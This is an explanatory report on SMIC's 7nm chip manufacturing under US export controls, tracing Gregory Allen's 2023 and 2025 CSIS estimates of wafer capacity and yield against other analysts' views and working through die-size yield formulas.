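# Gregory Allen's 2023 assessment of SMIC's 7nm chip capacity, and what SMIC has produced since

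## How SMIC came to make 7nm chips under export controls, 2018 to 2023

Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), based in Shanghai, is China's most advanced foundry (a company that makes chips other companies design). Since December 2020 the United States has restricted what SMIC can buy, to keep it from making the most advanced chips. SMIC nonetheless makes chips of the 7-nanometre (7nm) generation, including processors for Huawei's phones. It does not publish how many 7nm chips it can make or what share of them work.

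Gregory C. Allen, a director at the Washington think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), estimated both in his October 2023 paper *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel*. He relied heavily on unnamed industry sources and concluded that the controls had come too late to stop SMIC from building a large 7nm factory.

### Nodes, wafers and light

A process node, such as 14nm or 7nm, is a label for a generation of chip manufacturing. A smaller number means denser transistors, but nothing on a 7nm chip need measure seven nanometres. The foundry builds its chips on wafers, silicon discs 300mm across, and cuts each wafer into dies. One die makes one chip. Stray particles, misalignment and other faults ruin some of the dies, and the yield is the share that still work. Factory size comes in wafers per month (WPM), which can mean either what a plant could process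 or what it actually does process. For actual output, the arithmetic is simple:

usable chips per month = wafers per month × dies per wafer × yield

A plant that processes 1,000 wafers a month, with 500 dies on each and a yield of 50 percent, turns out 250,000 usable chips. If the yield doubles, so does the output, at almost no extra cost, because the foundry pays to process the whole wafer whether its dies work or not. (Larger dies also tend to have lower yields, which matters a good deal for AI chips.)

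The hardest part of reaching 7nm is lithography, the step in which a machine projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light. The light's wavelength limits how closely the machine can print lines in a single exposure. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light with a wavelength of 193nm, which is too long to print the densest layers of a 7nm chip in one exposure. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a much shorter wavelength, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them.

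A foundry without EUV can still make 7nm chips by multipatterning, which divides one dense layer among several exposures, each printing lines in the gaps between the others' lines. In a related technique, self-aligned quadruple patterning, each printed line serves as a template for four finer ones, and further exposures trim away the unwanted pieces.

TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that leads the industry, had already done this commercially. Its first 7nm process relied on DUV with triple and quadruple patterning, according to AnandTech's *TSMC Kicks Off Volume Production of 7nm Chips*. TSMC's annual report for 2018 dates volume production to the second quarter of that year, and by late 2018 Apple and Huawei were both selling phones with 7nm processors from TSMC. TSMC introduced a 7nm process that used EUV only in 2019, and described its yields as similar to those of the original. G. Dan Hutcheson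 of TechInsights, a Canadian firm that takes chips apart to see how they were made, was surprised at how many people later thought 7nm without EUV impossible or hopelessly uneconomic, and wrote in *Huawei Strikes Back* that it was "absolutely possible".

Making 7nm chips with DUV machines costs more than making them with EUV. Matthew Schleich and William Alan Reinsch wrote in CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China's Domestically Produced High-End Chip* that SMIC's method takes three to four passes through the DUV machine. Each extra pass ties up an expensive tool, so the same number of machines finishes fewer wafers, and it adds another chance to misalign the pattern or introduce a defect. Schleich and Reinsch warned that yield could be as low as 15 percent, far below the roughly 50 percent that Allen's sources reported. TSMC's experience suggests that a yield that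 low would have more to do with SMIC's inexperience than with DUV itself. The difficulties increase below 7nm. In *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean* (2022), the chip analyst Scotten Jones thought 5nm and even 3nm were theoretically possible without EUV, but with tight restrictions on chip designers and "spiraling costs".

### Huawei loses its foundry

SMIC's 7nm work might have mattered much less if Huawei could have kept buying from TSMC. On 16 May 2019 the US Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List. Anyone sending a listed company goods covered by US export rules needs a licence. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, restated the grounds for the listing in *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020). They included a criminal indictment accusing Huawei of breaking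 US law and deceiving investigators. Allen traces the case to sales to Iran that violated US sanctions.

The listing did not cut off Huawei's main source of advanced chips. Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon designed the chips and TSMC made them in Taiwan, an arrangement the rules did not cover at the time. Industry sources told Allen that American chip companies were losing Huawei's business mainly because Huawei was replacing their products with its own designs.

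The US government therefore restricted the foundries that made Huawei's chips. A rule in the Federal Register (2020), effective 15 May 2020, required a foreign foundry to get a US licence before supplying Huawei with a chip based on a Huawei design, if equipment essential to making or testing the chip was derived from certain US technology. The rule covered TSMC because every 7nm factory used controlled US technology. Chips already in production on 15 May could still ship until 14 September.

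The May rule still let Huawei buy foreign-made chips that other companies had designed, and Huawei stockpiled them. On 17 August BIS extended the control to transactions in which Huawei was a party, for instance as purchaser or end user. TSMC stopped making Huawei's 7nm 5G chips in September.

Huawei's revenue fell 28.5 percent between 2020 and 2021. Early in 2023 it told investors it hoped to sell 30 million phones that year, down from 240 million in 2019. Huawei still had HiSilicon's chip designers, but it needed a foundry inside China. SMIC had been producing 14nm chips commercially since 2019.

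### What SMIC could still buy

The most effective restriction on SMIC, the blocked sale of an EUV machine, came before the US added the company to its Entity List. In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell the machine to a Chinese customer, which Nikkei and others identified as SMIC. Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale* reports that US officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. One source told Reuters that American parts made up less than 25 percent of the machine's value, the share needed to give the US jurisdiction. The officials then lobbied the Dutch government, and at one point gave the prime minister an intelligence report. The licence expired unused on 30 June 2019, and the Dutch did not renew it. Shah, Dey and Peverieri reported for Reuters in 2026 that ASML still denied ever shipping an EUV machine to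 China, after US officials voiced concern that one had arrived there.

The loss of EUV made it harder for SMIC to go beyond 7nm, but SMIC could still reach 7nm with DUV. Its Entity List entry, effective 18 December 2020, was meant to close that route. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) cites SMIC's ties to the Chinese military-industrial complex. BIS would presume denial of licence applications for items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10nm and below, including EUV technology, and would judge all other applications case by case.

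Very little equipment is uniquely required for 7nm. A factory needs machines to deposit thin films, etch them, clean the wafer and inspect the result, and nearly all the models that work for 10nm or 7nm chips also work for 14nm. Foundries rely on this overlap when they move a production line to a newer node. Industry sources told Allen that the share of equipment reused between these nodes was "sometimes higher than 90 percent". The sources are anonymous and the figure is the high end of a range, but the loophole would be nearly as large at 70 percent. A supplier could truthfully write on its application that a tool had uses at 14nm, and the reviewers, who followed the wording of the rule, frequently approved it. On Allen's reading, the listing definitely blocked almost nothing except EUV equipment, and American companies are not the main suppliers of EUV equipment.

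Another gap was that the listing applied only to items under US jurisdiction. American toolmakers built many of their machines in places such as Singapore and Malaysia, and some of that equipment needed no licence. Within weeks of the listing, the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2021) pointed out that SMIC could still import US technology for chips above 10nm, and that it might already own much of what it needed to make chips below 10nm.

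SMIC's suppliers received 188 export licences worth nearly $42 billion, with more than nine in ten applications approved, according to a Reuters report in the Deccan Herald on data that Congress released in October 2021. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Approved Billions Worth of Export Licenses for Suppliers of Huawei, SMIC* (2021) gives the period as 9 November 2020 to 20 April 2021, so the count begins more than five weeks before SMIC's listing took effect.

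The $42 billion is the value of what suppliers had permission to sell, generally over four years, and the Commerce Department noted that companies use only about half of all licences. Of the 188 licences, 121 covered non-sensitive goods that needed a licence only because the buyer was on the list. The total therefore cannot show how much 7nm equipment reached SMIC, though it does show that the department usually approved applications in those months. Allen's sources reported that after August 2021, BIS typically denied nearly all applications for SMIC's most advanced plants.

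### The rules of October 2022

The Biden administration kept the earlier company listings in force, and on 7 October 2022 it added restrictions on China as a whole. It wanted to push Chinese production of logic chips, the kind that process data, back to nodes less advanced than 14nm. As Allen describes them, the rules banned exports of a narrow set of advanced deposition machines and sharply limited the help that Americans could give to advanced Chinese factories. Most other equipment fell under an end-use control, which bans a sale only if the seller knows that the goods will serve a prohibited purpose, and these purposes now included making logic chips at 16nm or below. A seller who knew that a plant made chips, but not at which node, also faced a near-total ban.

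This meant US suppliers could no longer ship anything to SN1 and SN2, SMIC's two advanced factories in Shanghai. SN1 mainly makes 14nm chips, and SN2 is for 7nm and below. The ban also covered spare parts and maintenance, and the administration hoped that without them the existing production lines would have to close or switch to older products.

SMIC already had the machines, however, having bought heavily both before and after its 2020 listing. It may also have stockpiled a large number of spare parts. It could still turn to Japanese and Dutch suppliers, since Japan's equipment controls took effect only in late July 2023 and the Dutch ones that September. Chinese toolmakers could not have filled the gap alone. Industry experts told Allen that together they could make less than 10 percent of the types of advanced machine that a 7nm plant needs. By this stage, the main thing SMIC lacked was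 practice with its equipment.

### From a bitcoin miner to the Mate 60 Pro

SMIC got some of its practice with 7nm production by making chips for bitcoin mining. In July 2022, news broke that TechInsights had found SMIC's 7nm technology in a chip from the MinerVa bitcoin miner, and Allen thinks sales may have begun a year earlier. SMIC made the chip with N+1, its first 7nm-class process. Mining chips are a relatively easy first product because they don't need dense static random-access memory (SRAM), the fast memory that a phone processor has on the same die.

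Some analysts doubted that N+1 deserved the 7nm label, but Jones settled on 7nm "class" after comparing its dimensions with those of TSMC's 10nm process. N+1 uses FinFETs, transistors with upright fins of silicon, and its fins are spaced more widely than TSMC's. Its gates and second layer of wiring have the same spacing as TSMC's. But SMIC made the standard blocks of logic much shorter, at 6 wiring tracks high against TSMC's 8.25, and so fitted about 89 million transistors into a square millimetre, close to the density of TSMC's and Samsung's first 7nm processes. Jones also thought that SMIC could reasonably aim for a second-generation version in 2023.

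In *SMIC's Next Generation Process*, Jason Abt of TechInsights guessed that SMIC's 7nm output was "very limited" because the chips are hard to make without EUV lithography. He added that a teardown reveals a chip's structures, materials and dimensions, but not which machines made it.

Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro on 29 August 2023, while the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, was visiting China. The phone had 5G, although export controls had cut Huawei off from 5G chips, and its published specifications did not cover the processor's performance. TechInsights had one in its Ottawa laboratory within a week of the phone going on sale in China. Its engineers removed the packaging from the processor, the Kirin 9000S, and found a die of 107 square millimetres with features that they recognised as SMIC's work. They then measured the chip to identify its process node. Its critical dimensions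 were smaller than those of SMIC's 14nm process and larger than those of the 5nm chips in TechInsights' records, and the spacing of its gates, fins and lowest wiring layers matched 7nm.

TechInsights also used these measurements to identify which 7nm process it was. Hutcheson explains that TechInsights called it N+2 because the logic blocks were shorter and took up less area than in N+1. SMIC did not make this identification itself. It had mentioned an N+2 process in 2020, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's New Mystery 7nm Chip from Chinese Fab Defies US Sanctions* it had never confirmed making 7nm chips. Unlike the mining chip, the Kirin had embedded SRAM and the other parts of a complete phone processor, which TechInsights had not previously seen from a Chinese foundry at this level without EUV.

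SMIC had been working on N+2 since at least early 2020, so it was not a quick response to the October 2022 rules. No one could tell from a teardown how many of the chips SMIC could make. On 19 September, three weeks after the launch, Raimondo said the United States had seen "no evidence" that China could produce 7nm chips at scale.

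## What Allen estimated and forecast in October 2023

Raimondo had said only that she had no evidence of 7nm production at scale. A few weeks later, Allen's paper for CSIS gave figures for the scale of production. Most of them came from unnamed industry sources, and some are hard to reconcile.

### Wafers and yield

The public figures were all for SN1, SMIC's 14nm factory. SN1 was processing 3,000 wafers a month in late 2019 and 6,000 in June 2020, and SMIC said it had capacity for 15,000 by the end of that year. SMIC had expected to reach its target of 35,000 by the end of 2022, and Allen thought it probably had by the time he wrote.

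Outsiders knew much less about SN2, where SMIC makes its 7nm chips. Guolian Securities, a Chinese investment advisory firm, reported in June 2020 that SMIC planned 35,000 WPM of 7nm capacity there as well, but gave no date. An undated list of Chinese factories in Evertiq's *China is beefing up its wafer capacity* shows SN2 still under construction, with the same planned capacity but none yet in operation.

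Allen's figure for SMIC's capacity in October 2023 came from one industry source, who put FinFET capacity (14nm and 7nm combined) at 35,000 WPM across SN1 and SN2. The source said roughly a third of this, or about 11,700 WPM, was devoted to 7nm. That leaves only about 23,000 WPM for 14nm, well short of the 35,000 WPM that Allen guessed SN1 alone had reached. Allen does not reconcile the two figures.

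For his near-term forecast, Allen drew on T.P. Huang, an independent analyst who estimated how many lithography machines SMIC was buying. Huang thought that by the end of 2023 SMIC would have legally acquired enough advanced DUV machines to eventually support more than 50,000 FinFET WPM. He also projected, from a SMIC notice, that all of SN2's equipment would be in place by July 2024. Allen's industry sources called Huang's estimate reasonable and said that SMIC would probably reach 50,000 WPM across SN1 and SN2 by the end of 2024. Their claim is stronger than Huang's, because Huang counted machines at all of SMIC's factories, and Allen admitted that it was unclear how many of them were at SN1 and SN2.

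The 50,000 figure includes 14nm as well as 7nm. Allen presumed that SMIC would not move all its machines to 7nm at once, because it had 14nm customers to serve. Digitimes (2023) had reported in June that SMIC was still offering 14nm production. If 7nm had kept its one-third share, 50,000 FinFET WPM would have included about 16,700 WPM of 7nm.

Allen also forecast that SMIC would "likely soon achieve" 35,000 WPM of 7nm capacity with a decent yield, though he didn't say how soon. To get there by the end of 2024, within a total FinFET capacity of 50,000 WPM, SMIC would have had to raise 7nm's share from a third to 70 percent and cut 14nm from about 23,000 WPM to 15,000. The 35,000 figure therefore makes more sense as a forecast for a later year.

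Industry sources told Allen that about 50 percent of SMIC's 7nm chips were usable. He compared this with the 76 percent yield of TSMC's early 7nm production in 2017, before TSMC used EUV. The comparison is rough because he did not give a die size for either figure. He expected SMIC's yield to rise as ASML delivered more DUV machines and SMIC gained experience with N+2, but thought it might never match the yield TSMC achieved with EUV.

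### From wafers to phones and AI chips

Allen then worked out what SN2 could produce at its full planned size. At a hypothetical yield of 100 percent, with 550 Huawei phone chips on each wafer:

35,000 wafers × 12 months × 550 chips = 231 million chips a year

The figure of 550 dies per wafer is about right. A 300mm wafer has an area of roughly 70,700 square millimetres, and TechInsights measured the Kirin 9000S at 107 square millimetres, so a wafer would hold about 660 dies if no area were wasted. Losses at the curved edge and the gaps left for sawing reduce that to between 550 and 600.

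The capacity and yield used in this calculation are far higher than Allen thought SMIC had in 2023. With 11,700 wafers per month and a 50 percent yield, it gives 38 to 39 million chips a year, about a sixth of the headline number.

That would have been enough for Huawei's immediate plans. Huawei's revised projections were for sales of about 40 million phones in 2023, roughly half of them with the new chip. Allen cites analysts with ties to Huawei's supply chain, who reported that the company expected to sell 60 million phones in 2024, most or all with chips made by SMIC. At a 50 percent yield, making 60 million chips would take about 18,200 wafers per month, more than one and a half times SMIC's estimated 7nm capacity. Without expanding that capacity, SMIC would need a yield of about 78 percent.

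Allen's cost estimate uses the same 420,000 wafers a year. He assumed that Huawei paid SMIC about what Apple had paid TSMC for 7nm wafers, $10,000 each, and concluded that $4.2 billion in annual subsidies would buy SN2's entire output. That is the full price of the wafers, but the state would have to cover only the losses, since Huawei would earn money from the phones. Allen had no figures for SMIC's actual prices or costs.

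At Allen's assumed price of $10,000 a wafer, each usable Kirin costs about $18 at full yield and $36 at 50 percent, before packaging and testing. Fomalhaut Techno Solutions, a research company in Tokyo, estimated in 2022 that Apple was paying TSMC $46 for each 5nm chip and $110 for each 4nm chip. On these numbers, a 50 percent yield would reduce Huawei's margins, but the chip would still be cheap enough for a premium phone.

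Allen was more worried about AI chips than phones because he expected the Chinese military to get the chips. Two days before the Mate 60 Pro came out, the chairman of the Chinese AI company iFlytek had said that Huawei's AI processors now matched Nvidia's A100, a 7nm chip from 2020. Allen wrote that if SMIC used its capacity for AI chips, it could make "perhaps 10 million per year even at low yields", but he did not show the calculation. Ten million chips from 420,000 wafers is about 24 usable chips per wafer.

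A month earlier, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) of the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis had published almost the same number in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, calculating that 30,000 WPM at a 50 percent yield would give more than 10 million dies the size of Nvidia's H100 each year. Both calculations use a 7nm capacity that SMIC did not yet have and leave no wafers for phones. They also depend on the yield of very large dies, which is lower than that of phone chips at the same defect density. Allen noted that AI chip makers usually move to a new node about two years after phone companies, so that defects have time to fall. He thought that even if Huawei got its chips, Chinese buyers would, for at least the next few years, prefer the reduced versions that Nvidia could legally sell them.

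### Why Allen expected SMIC to keep growing

Allen believed SMIC could keep expanding because it had several ways to get equipment, and the United States could block only some of them on its own. SMIC's stockpile of machines was already in China. According to a Financial Times analysis of customs data, China imported $5.0 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, and most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan. Dutch companies could keep delivering equipment under existing licences until 1 January 2024.

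The customs figures exclude components and spare parts, and Allen's sources said South Korean firms were replacing American suppliers of these. Several sources said Korean companies were also training Chinese staff to maintain equipment and run factories. This was important to his argument because the October 2022 rules could degrade SMIC's existing production lines only if parts and maintenance ran short.

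SMIC may also have obtained equipment illegally. Industry sources told Allen that it had set up a network of shell companies and partner firms to buy American equipment by deceiving the exporters. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis made a similar claim in ChinaTalk's *Huawei, SMIC, and Future of Export Controls*. He said toolmakers would concede that some Chinese companies were on the Entity List but add that ten new ones had appeared and were building factories. According to Patel, some of the equipment sold to these new companies was going to SMIC.

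Allen's best evidence that a stricter American ban might not be enough was the case of Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which makes flash memory. YMTC had been under a near-total US export ban since December 2022 and had to abandon its most advanced product, at least for a time. By the autumn of 2023, the press was reporting that subsidies, Dutch and Japanese tools, older American equipment and better Chinese equipment had given YMTC the confidence to restart advanced production. YMTC was unusually hard to hurt with a ban because it had been preparing for one since 2019, but SMIC had also had years of warning.

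Allen therefore doubted that even a complete US ban on sales to SMIC would shut SN1 and SN2. He saw a clear path to shutting them only if the United States, Japan and the Netherlands together restricted several categories of exports, especially raw materials, to the whole of China, simultaneously and without notice. He did not recommend this outright. He thought the case for it would be stronger if SMIC had indeed been evading the controls on a large scale, and that allies would be hard to persuade if SMIC had bought its equipment legally.

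His firm recommendations were more modest. He wanted South Korea, Germany and ideally the whole EU to adopt controls, and the allies to pass laws covering the transfer of know-how and the actions of overseas subsidiaries. He feared that without such laws, companies would get around the rules by rerouting sales, as Japanese chemical suppliers had done in 2019 by moving some production to South Korea. He also wanted the US and its allies to stop helping Chinese toolmakers and to crack down on third-party sales of parts. He wanted more money for enforcement and better intelligence on Chinese chipmaking.

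Allen concluded that export controls by the US and its allies appeared to have kept China from making chips more advanced than 7nm at a competitive cost, and from making any chips more advanced than 5nm. As recently as September 2022, SMIC had planned to eventually make 5nm chips at SN2, but no major chipmaker had ever mass-produced them without EUV.

### What he left open

Allen did not decide whether SMIC was diverting equipment illegally. Patel and colleagues had said flatly that it was. According to them, SMIC told toolmakers it was buying machines for 28nm production, which was legal, and then used them for 7nm. They gave no sources for this in the article, though elsewhere they cited rumours from China.

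Allen's sources disagreed. One called the diversion of spare parts and materials "rampant". Others said that the rumours of complete machines being diverted were entirely false, and that third parties, not American companies, were diverting the parts. Allen found no proof either way and asked the US government to investigate. He thought it at least plausible that SMIC's 28nm expansion was a cover, because other Chinese chipmakers had built factories meant to start at 28nm and move to newer nodes later. But SMIC also had plenty of real 28nm customers.

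According to a later Bloomberg story, reported by Reuters (Express Tribune, 2024), SMIC made the Huawei chip with machines from the American companies Applied Materials and Lam Research that it had obtained before the October 2022 ban. This supports the legal explanation for at least some of the equipment, but it doesn't settle how SMIC got its later machines or its spare parts.

SMIC could break US law by supplying the finished chips to Huawei even if it had bought every machine legally, because the 2020 rules covered chips made for Huawei with American technology. Republican committee chairs accused SMIC of this in a letter published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023), and Allen thought such a violation seemed to have occurred.

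He also left open how much subsidy SMIC and Huawei were getting, whether they could ever make 7nm chips at a profit without it, and how much advanced capacity SMIC meant to build in the end.

### Other judgments that autumn

Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, who were more impressed by SMIC than Allen was, estimated its capacity from its lithography machines. They assumed that each wafer had 60 layers that needed an advanced DUV machine, that one machine could print 165 layers an hour, and that SMIC's first 7nm factory would have 15 such machines by mid-2024. Running nonstop, 15 machines would print about 1.8 million layers in a 30-day month, enough for roughly 30,000 wafers. No machine runs nonstop, but some of their other assumptions were cautious. They counted 60 layers although they thought only about 40 were critical, and they halved ASML's quoted speed. The number of machines is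 the weak point of the estimate because it was hearsay.

They also thought the yield was good. Their sources in China put the defect density, the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre, at about 0.14, twice the figure for TSMC's newer processes. If defects land at random, about 86 percent of Kirin-sized dies would have none, compared with the 50 percent yield that Allen had heard. Part of the gap could come from chips that work but are too slow or use too much power, which are not included in a defect count. Patel and colleagues called this loss the more important unknown.

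On ChinaTalk, Patel said he believed the yield was decent because the transistors and wiring looked straight and even in TechInsights' images, and because benchmark scores varied little from one Mate 60 Pro to another. Scores had differed by as much as 10 percent among phones with a Qualcomm chip made on a low-yielding Samsung process. Patel admitted that this evidence was "soft". It is reason enough to doubt the 10 percent yield that some pundits were quoting, but it is too weak to show whether the yield was closer to 50 percent or 80 percent.

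Allen and SemiAnalysis disagreed most about 5nm. Patel and his colleagues at SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to produce a true 5nm chip in 2025 or 2026. They estimated that making it without EUV would raise the cost of lithography by 55 to 60 percent. But lithography is only about 30 percent of the cost of processing a 5nm wafer, so the total would rise by about 20 percent, plus the cost of a lower yield. They considered this affordable with Chinese subsidies, whereas Allen expected SMIC's 5nm economics to be poor.

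US officials were more doubtful. At the September hearing, Raimondo introduced her remark about scale as "the only good news if there is any" (transcript in House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, *Chips on the Table*, 2024). She was describing what the government had seen three weeks after the phone came out, which is weak evidence about what SMIC could do. In October she told a Senate committee that the reports were "incredibly disturbing" and that her department needed "different tools", according to The Standard's *US seeks tighter clamp after Huawei jolt*.

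Thea Kendler, the assistant secretary in charge of export administration, testified on 12 December, after Allen's paper was out. Tom's Hardware's *US officials doubt China's SMIC foundry can produce enough 7nm chips* quotes her as doubting both the chip's performance and its yield. She also said the chip was worse than what Huawei had years earlier, which she took as a sign that the controls were working. The comparison was fair, since TSMC had made Huawei's 2020 phone processor on a 5nm process, but it has little bearing on how many chips SMIC could make. Allen expected SMIC to produce a great many chips even though his sources also thought its yield was well below TSMC's, because a foundry with enough wafers and a patient government can tolerate a lot of waste.

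Schleich and Reinsch, who were also at Allen's institute, CSIS, were closer to Kendler's view. They expected 7nm production without EUV to be unprofitable and unsustainable in the long run, and called the lack of EUV a "hard stop" on anything smaller. TechInsights, however, thought 5nm was achievable with multipatterning, as *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* explains.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, accepted that SMIC could make 7nm chips but thought this might set China back. ChinaTalk's *Huawei's Breakthrough* (2023) quotes him as arguing that China could get past 5nm only by learning to build its own lithography machines, starting with technology from around 2000. He saw a 7nm chip made on foreign tools as a propaganda victory that could distract China's leaders from that slow work. Allen cited the argument as a reason to think the export controls had some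 strategic value.

Thompson's argument depends on China neglecting its own toolmakers while it pursued 7nm, but Allen's paper presents evidence that it was not. The ten largest Chinese equipment companies had revenue of $2.2 billion in the first half of 2023, up 39 percent on 2022. By one estimate, Chinese toolmakers had 25 percent of their home market in the first ten months of 2022, up from 8.5 percent in 2020. However, nearly all of these sales were for older nodes, and the growth doesn't show progress in lithography, which Thompson cared about most.

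### Allen's testable claims

Later evidence can test eight of the claims in Allen's paper:

1. In October 2023 SMIC had 35,000 WPM of FinFET capacity across SN1 and SN2, about a third of it devoted to 7nm.
2. SMIC's 7nm yield was about 50 percent and would improve, though it might never match TSMC's yield with EUV.
3. FinFET capacity at SN1 and SN2, with 14nm and 7nm counted together, would probably reach 50,000 WPM by the end of 2024.
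4. SMIC would "soon" have 35,000 WPM of capacity for 7nm alone.
5. Huawei would sell about 60 million phones in 2024, most or all of them with processors made by SMIC (a forecast that Allen cited from industry analysts).
6. With its planned 7nm capacity, SMIC could make perhaps 10 million AI chips a year, even at low yields.
7. Without EUV, SMIC could not make chips beyond 7nm at a competitive cost, or chips beyond 5nm at all.
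8. The controls in force in October 2023 would not stop SMIC from expanding its 7nm production, and even a complete US ban on sales to SMIC might not shut SN1 and SN2.

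## Allen's revised figures of March 2025 and the arithmetic of yield

Allen revised several of these figures on 7 March 2025 in a CSIS paper, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. Its figures on SMIC again rest largely on unnamed industry sources. The paper puts 7nm production at about 20,000 wafers a month, all of it at SN2. It gives yields of 50 to 70 percent for Huawei's phone processors and about 20 percent for Huawei's Ascend 910B AI chip, which has a much larger die.

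| | October 2023 paper | March 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| 7nm wafers per month | about 11,700 | about 20,000 |
| Yield | about 50 percent, die size not given | 50–70 percent on phone chips, about 20 percent on AI chips |
| FinFET wafers per month that SMIC's lithography machines could support | more than 50,000 by the end of 2023 | 85,000 |
| Forecast | 50,000 WPM of FinFET capacity by the end of 2024, and 35,000 WPM of 7nm "soon" | 50,000 WPM of 7nm by the end of 2025 |

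On these figures, 7nm production grew by about 70 percent in seventeen months but was still well short of 35,000 WPM. Allen gave no new total for SMIC's operating 14nm and 7nm capacity, so the paper doesn't show whether the forecast of 50,000 FinFET WPM came true. The forecast could have been right, since 7nm production was already more than a third of that total.

### Enough lithography, too few other tools

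In December 2024, industry sources told CSIS that SMIC had enough DUV machines to process 85,000 FinFET wafers a month across SN1 and SN2. It had reportedly stockpiled them before the Dutch export controls of 2023. A shortage of American tools for etching, deposition, inspection and metrology (the measurement of features on the wafer) held back 7nm production. A wafer goes through these steps repeatedly between exposures, so a factory can be short of capacity even when some of its lithography machines are idle.

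The shortage also kept the yield down. Engineers use inspection and metrology tools to find the causes of defects, and they learn by running wafers, so a factory with few tools and low production raises its yield slowly.

According to the same sources, SMIC got the missing tools from other companies inside China. Two chipmakers, SiEn and Pensun, had bought American equipment after telling the suppliers that they would use it only for chips less advanced than 14nm. They also denied any connection with Huawei. The rules restricted much of this equipment only for certain end uses and end users, so the suppliers could often ship it without a licence. SiEn and Pensun then had too few customers to use it fully, and some of it never ran. One source described their approach as "buy everything you can, while you can". Huawei's own factory in Dongguan had acquired similar equipment.

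Huawei arranged for the tools to go to SN2. The parties negotiated the sale in the last quarter of 2024 and completed it in the first quarter of 2025, and the sources believed that all the equipment SMIC wanted was by then installed or waiting on site. Moving the equipment legally would have required new export licences. But Allen points out that SMIC was already breaking US law by making 7nm chips with American equipment, so the licence requirement was not much of an obstacle.

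In 2023 Allen's sources had disagreed about whether complete machines were being diverted to SMIC at all. The new account adds company names and dates and resembles the scheme that Patel and colleagues had alleged, but its sources are still anonymous. Allen's *DeepSeek*, his testimony to a House subcommittee in April 2025, repeats the account and relies on the same kind of source, so it doesn't corroborate the paper.

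With the new tools, SMIC expected to reach 50,000 WPM of 7nm by the end of 2025, two and a half times its production at the time. (In September 2025 SemiAnalysis conservatively projected 45,000 WPM for 7nm and below by that date.) The next constraint would be floor space. SMIC's public statements implied a maximum of 85,000 WPM for SN1 and SN2 together, split evenly, or about 42,500 for SN2, which is less than the expected 50,000. Allen could not tell whether SMIC meant to make some 7nm chips at SN1 or had found room for more at SN2.

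By Allen's account, SN2 was still short of tools five months after July 2024, when Huang had projected that all its equipment would be in place. Huang's estimate of lithography capacity, "more than 50,000" FinFET WPM, was better, and if anything too low. But lithography capacity turned out to be a poor guide to output. Patel and colleagues had also counted lithography machines, and their estimate of 30,000 WPM by mid-2024 was 50% higher than the 20,000 that Allen later reported.

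### How die size changes yield

A yield of 20 percent sounds like a collapse from the 50 percent of 2023, but the two figures probably describe dies of very different sizes. The link between them is SMIC's defect density. Cutress (2020), in *'Better Yield on 5nm than 7nm'*, wrote that anything below 0.5 defects per square centimetre is usually good. If defects land at random, a die of area *A* on a process with defect density *D* catches *A × D* of them on average, and the chance that it catches none is:

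yield = e^(−*A × D*)

When dies average one defect each, a die has a 37 percent chance of having none. Doubling the area squares the yield, so a process that yields 50 percent on one die yields 25 percent on a die twice as large. An analyst can therefore convert the yield on one chip into the yield on another without first knowing the defect density.

CSIS reports that Nvidia's A100, which TSMC made on its 7nm process in 2020, had a defect-free yield of about 41.5 percent, while Apple's A12 phone processor had more than 90 percent at roughly the same defect rate. The A100 measures 826 square millimetres, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Unveils Its Next-Generation 7nm Ampere A100 GPU for Data Centers*, and the A12 measures 83.27, according to AnandTech's *The Apple A12*.

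1. The A100's yield of 0.415 over 8.26 square centimetres implies a defect density of about 0.106.
2. The A12, at 0.83 square centimetres, would then catch 0.089 defects on average.
3. Its yield would be e^(−0.089), or a little over 91 percent.

That matches the report, though "more than 90 percent" is an easy target to hit.

The 910B die measures 21.32 by 31.22 millimetres, or 665.61 square millimetres (Tom's Hardware). By the same calculation, a 20 percent yield on it implies that SMIC's process has a defect density of 0.24 per square centimetre. That is respectable by Cutress's standard, although it is more than twice TSMC's. TSMC would have got a yield of about 49 percent on a die of this size, which is a fairer comparison for SMIC's 20 percent than the 41.5 percent Allen quotes for the larger A100.

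A defect density of 0.24 would give a yield of 77 percent on the Kirin 9000S, which measures 107 square millimetres. That is above the 70 percent at the top of Allen's range for phone chips. The mismatch is larger when the calculation starts from the phone chips, because yields of 50 to 70 percent on them would imply yields of 1 to 11 percent on the 910B.

Part of the gap comes from using an old phone chip. (The figure of 107 square millimetres also excludes the seals around the circuit. *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, n+2) Transistor Characterization Analysis*, from TechInsights, gives full die dimensions that come to about 111, but this lowers the result by less than a percentage point.) By late 2024 Huawei was selling the Mate 70 Pro+ with a newer processor, the Kirin 9020, which TechInsights found was made on the same N+2 process (Wccftech). The research group Epoch AI gives its size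 as 137 square millimetres, for which the formula gives a yield of 72 percent, just above Allen's range.

Clustering could account for the rest. Real defects tend to bunch together, so some patches of a wafer are bad for dies of any size and others are clean enough even for large ones. Yield then depends less on die size than the simple formula predicts. *Statistical Yield Modeling for IC Manufacture* calls that formula "badly pessimistic" for large chips. Engineers often replace it with the negative binomial model, which *Chiplet Actuary* (2022) writes as:

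yield = (1 + *A × D* / *c*)^(−*c*)

Here *c* measures clustering, and a lower value means the defects are more bunched. *Lifecycle Cost-Effectiveness Modeling for Redundancy-Enhanced Multi-Chiplet Architectures* (2026) prefers this model for the same reason. Nobody outside SMIC knows the value of *c* for N+2, so the rows below show the effect of different values, each starting from a 20 percent yield on the 910B.

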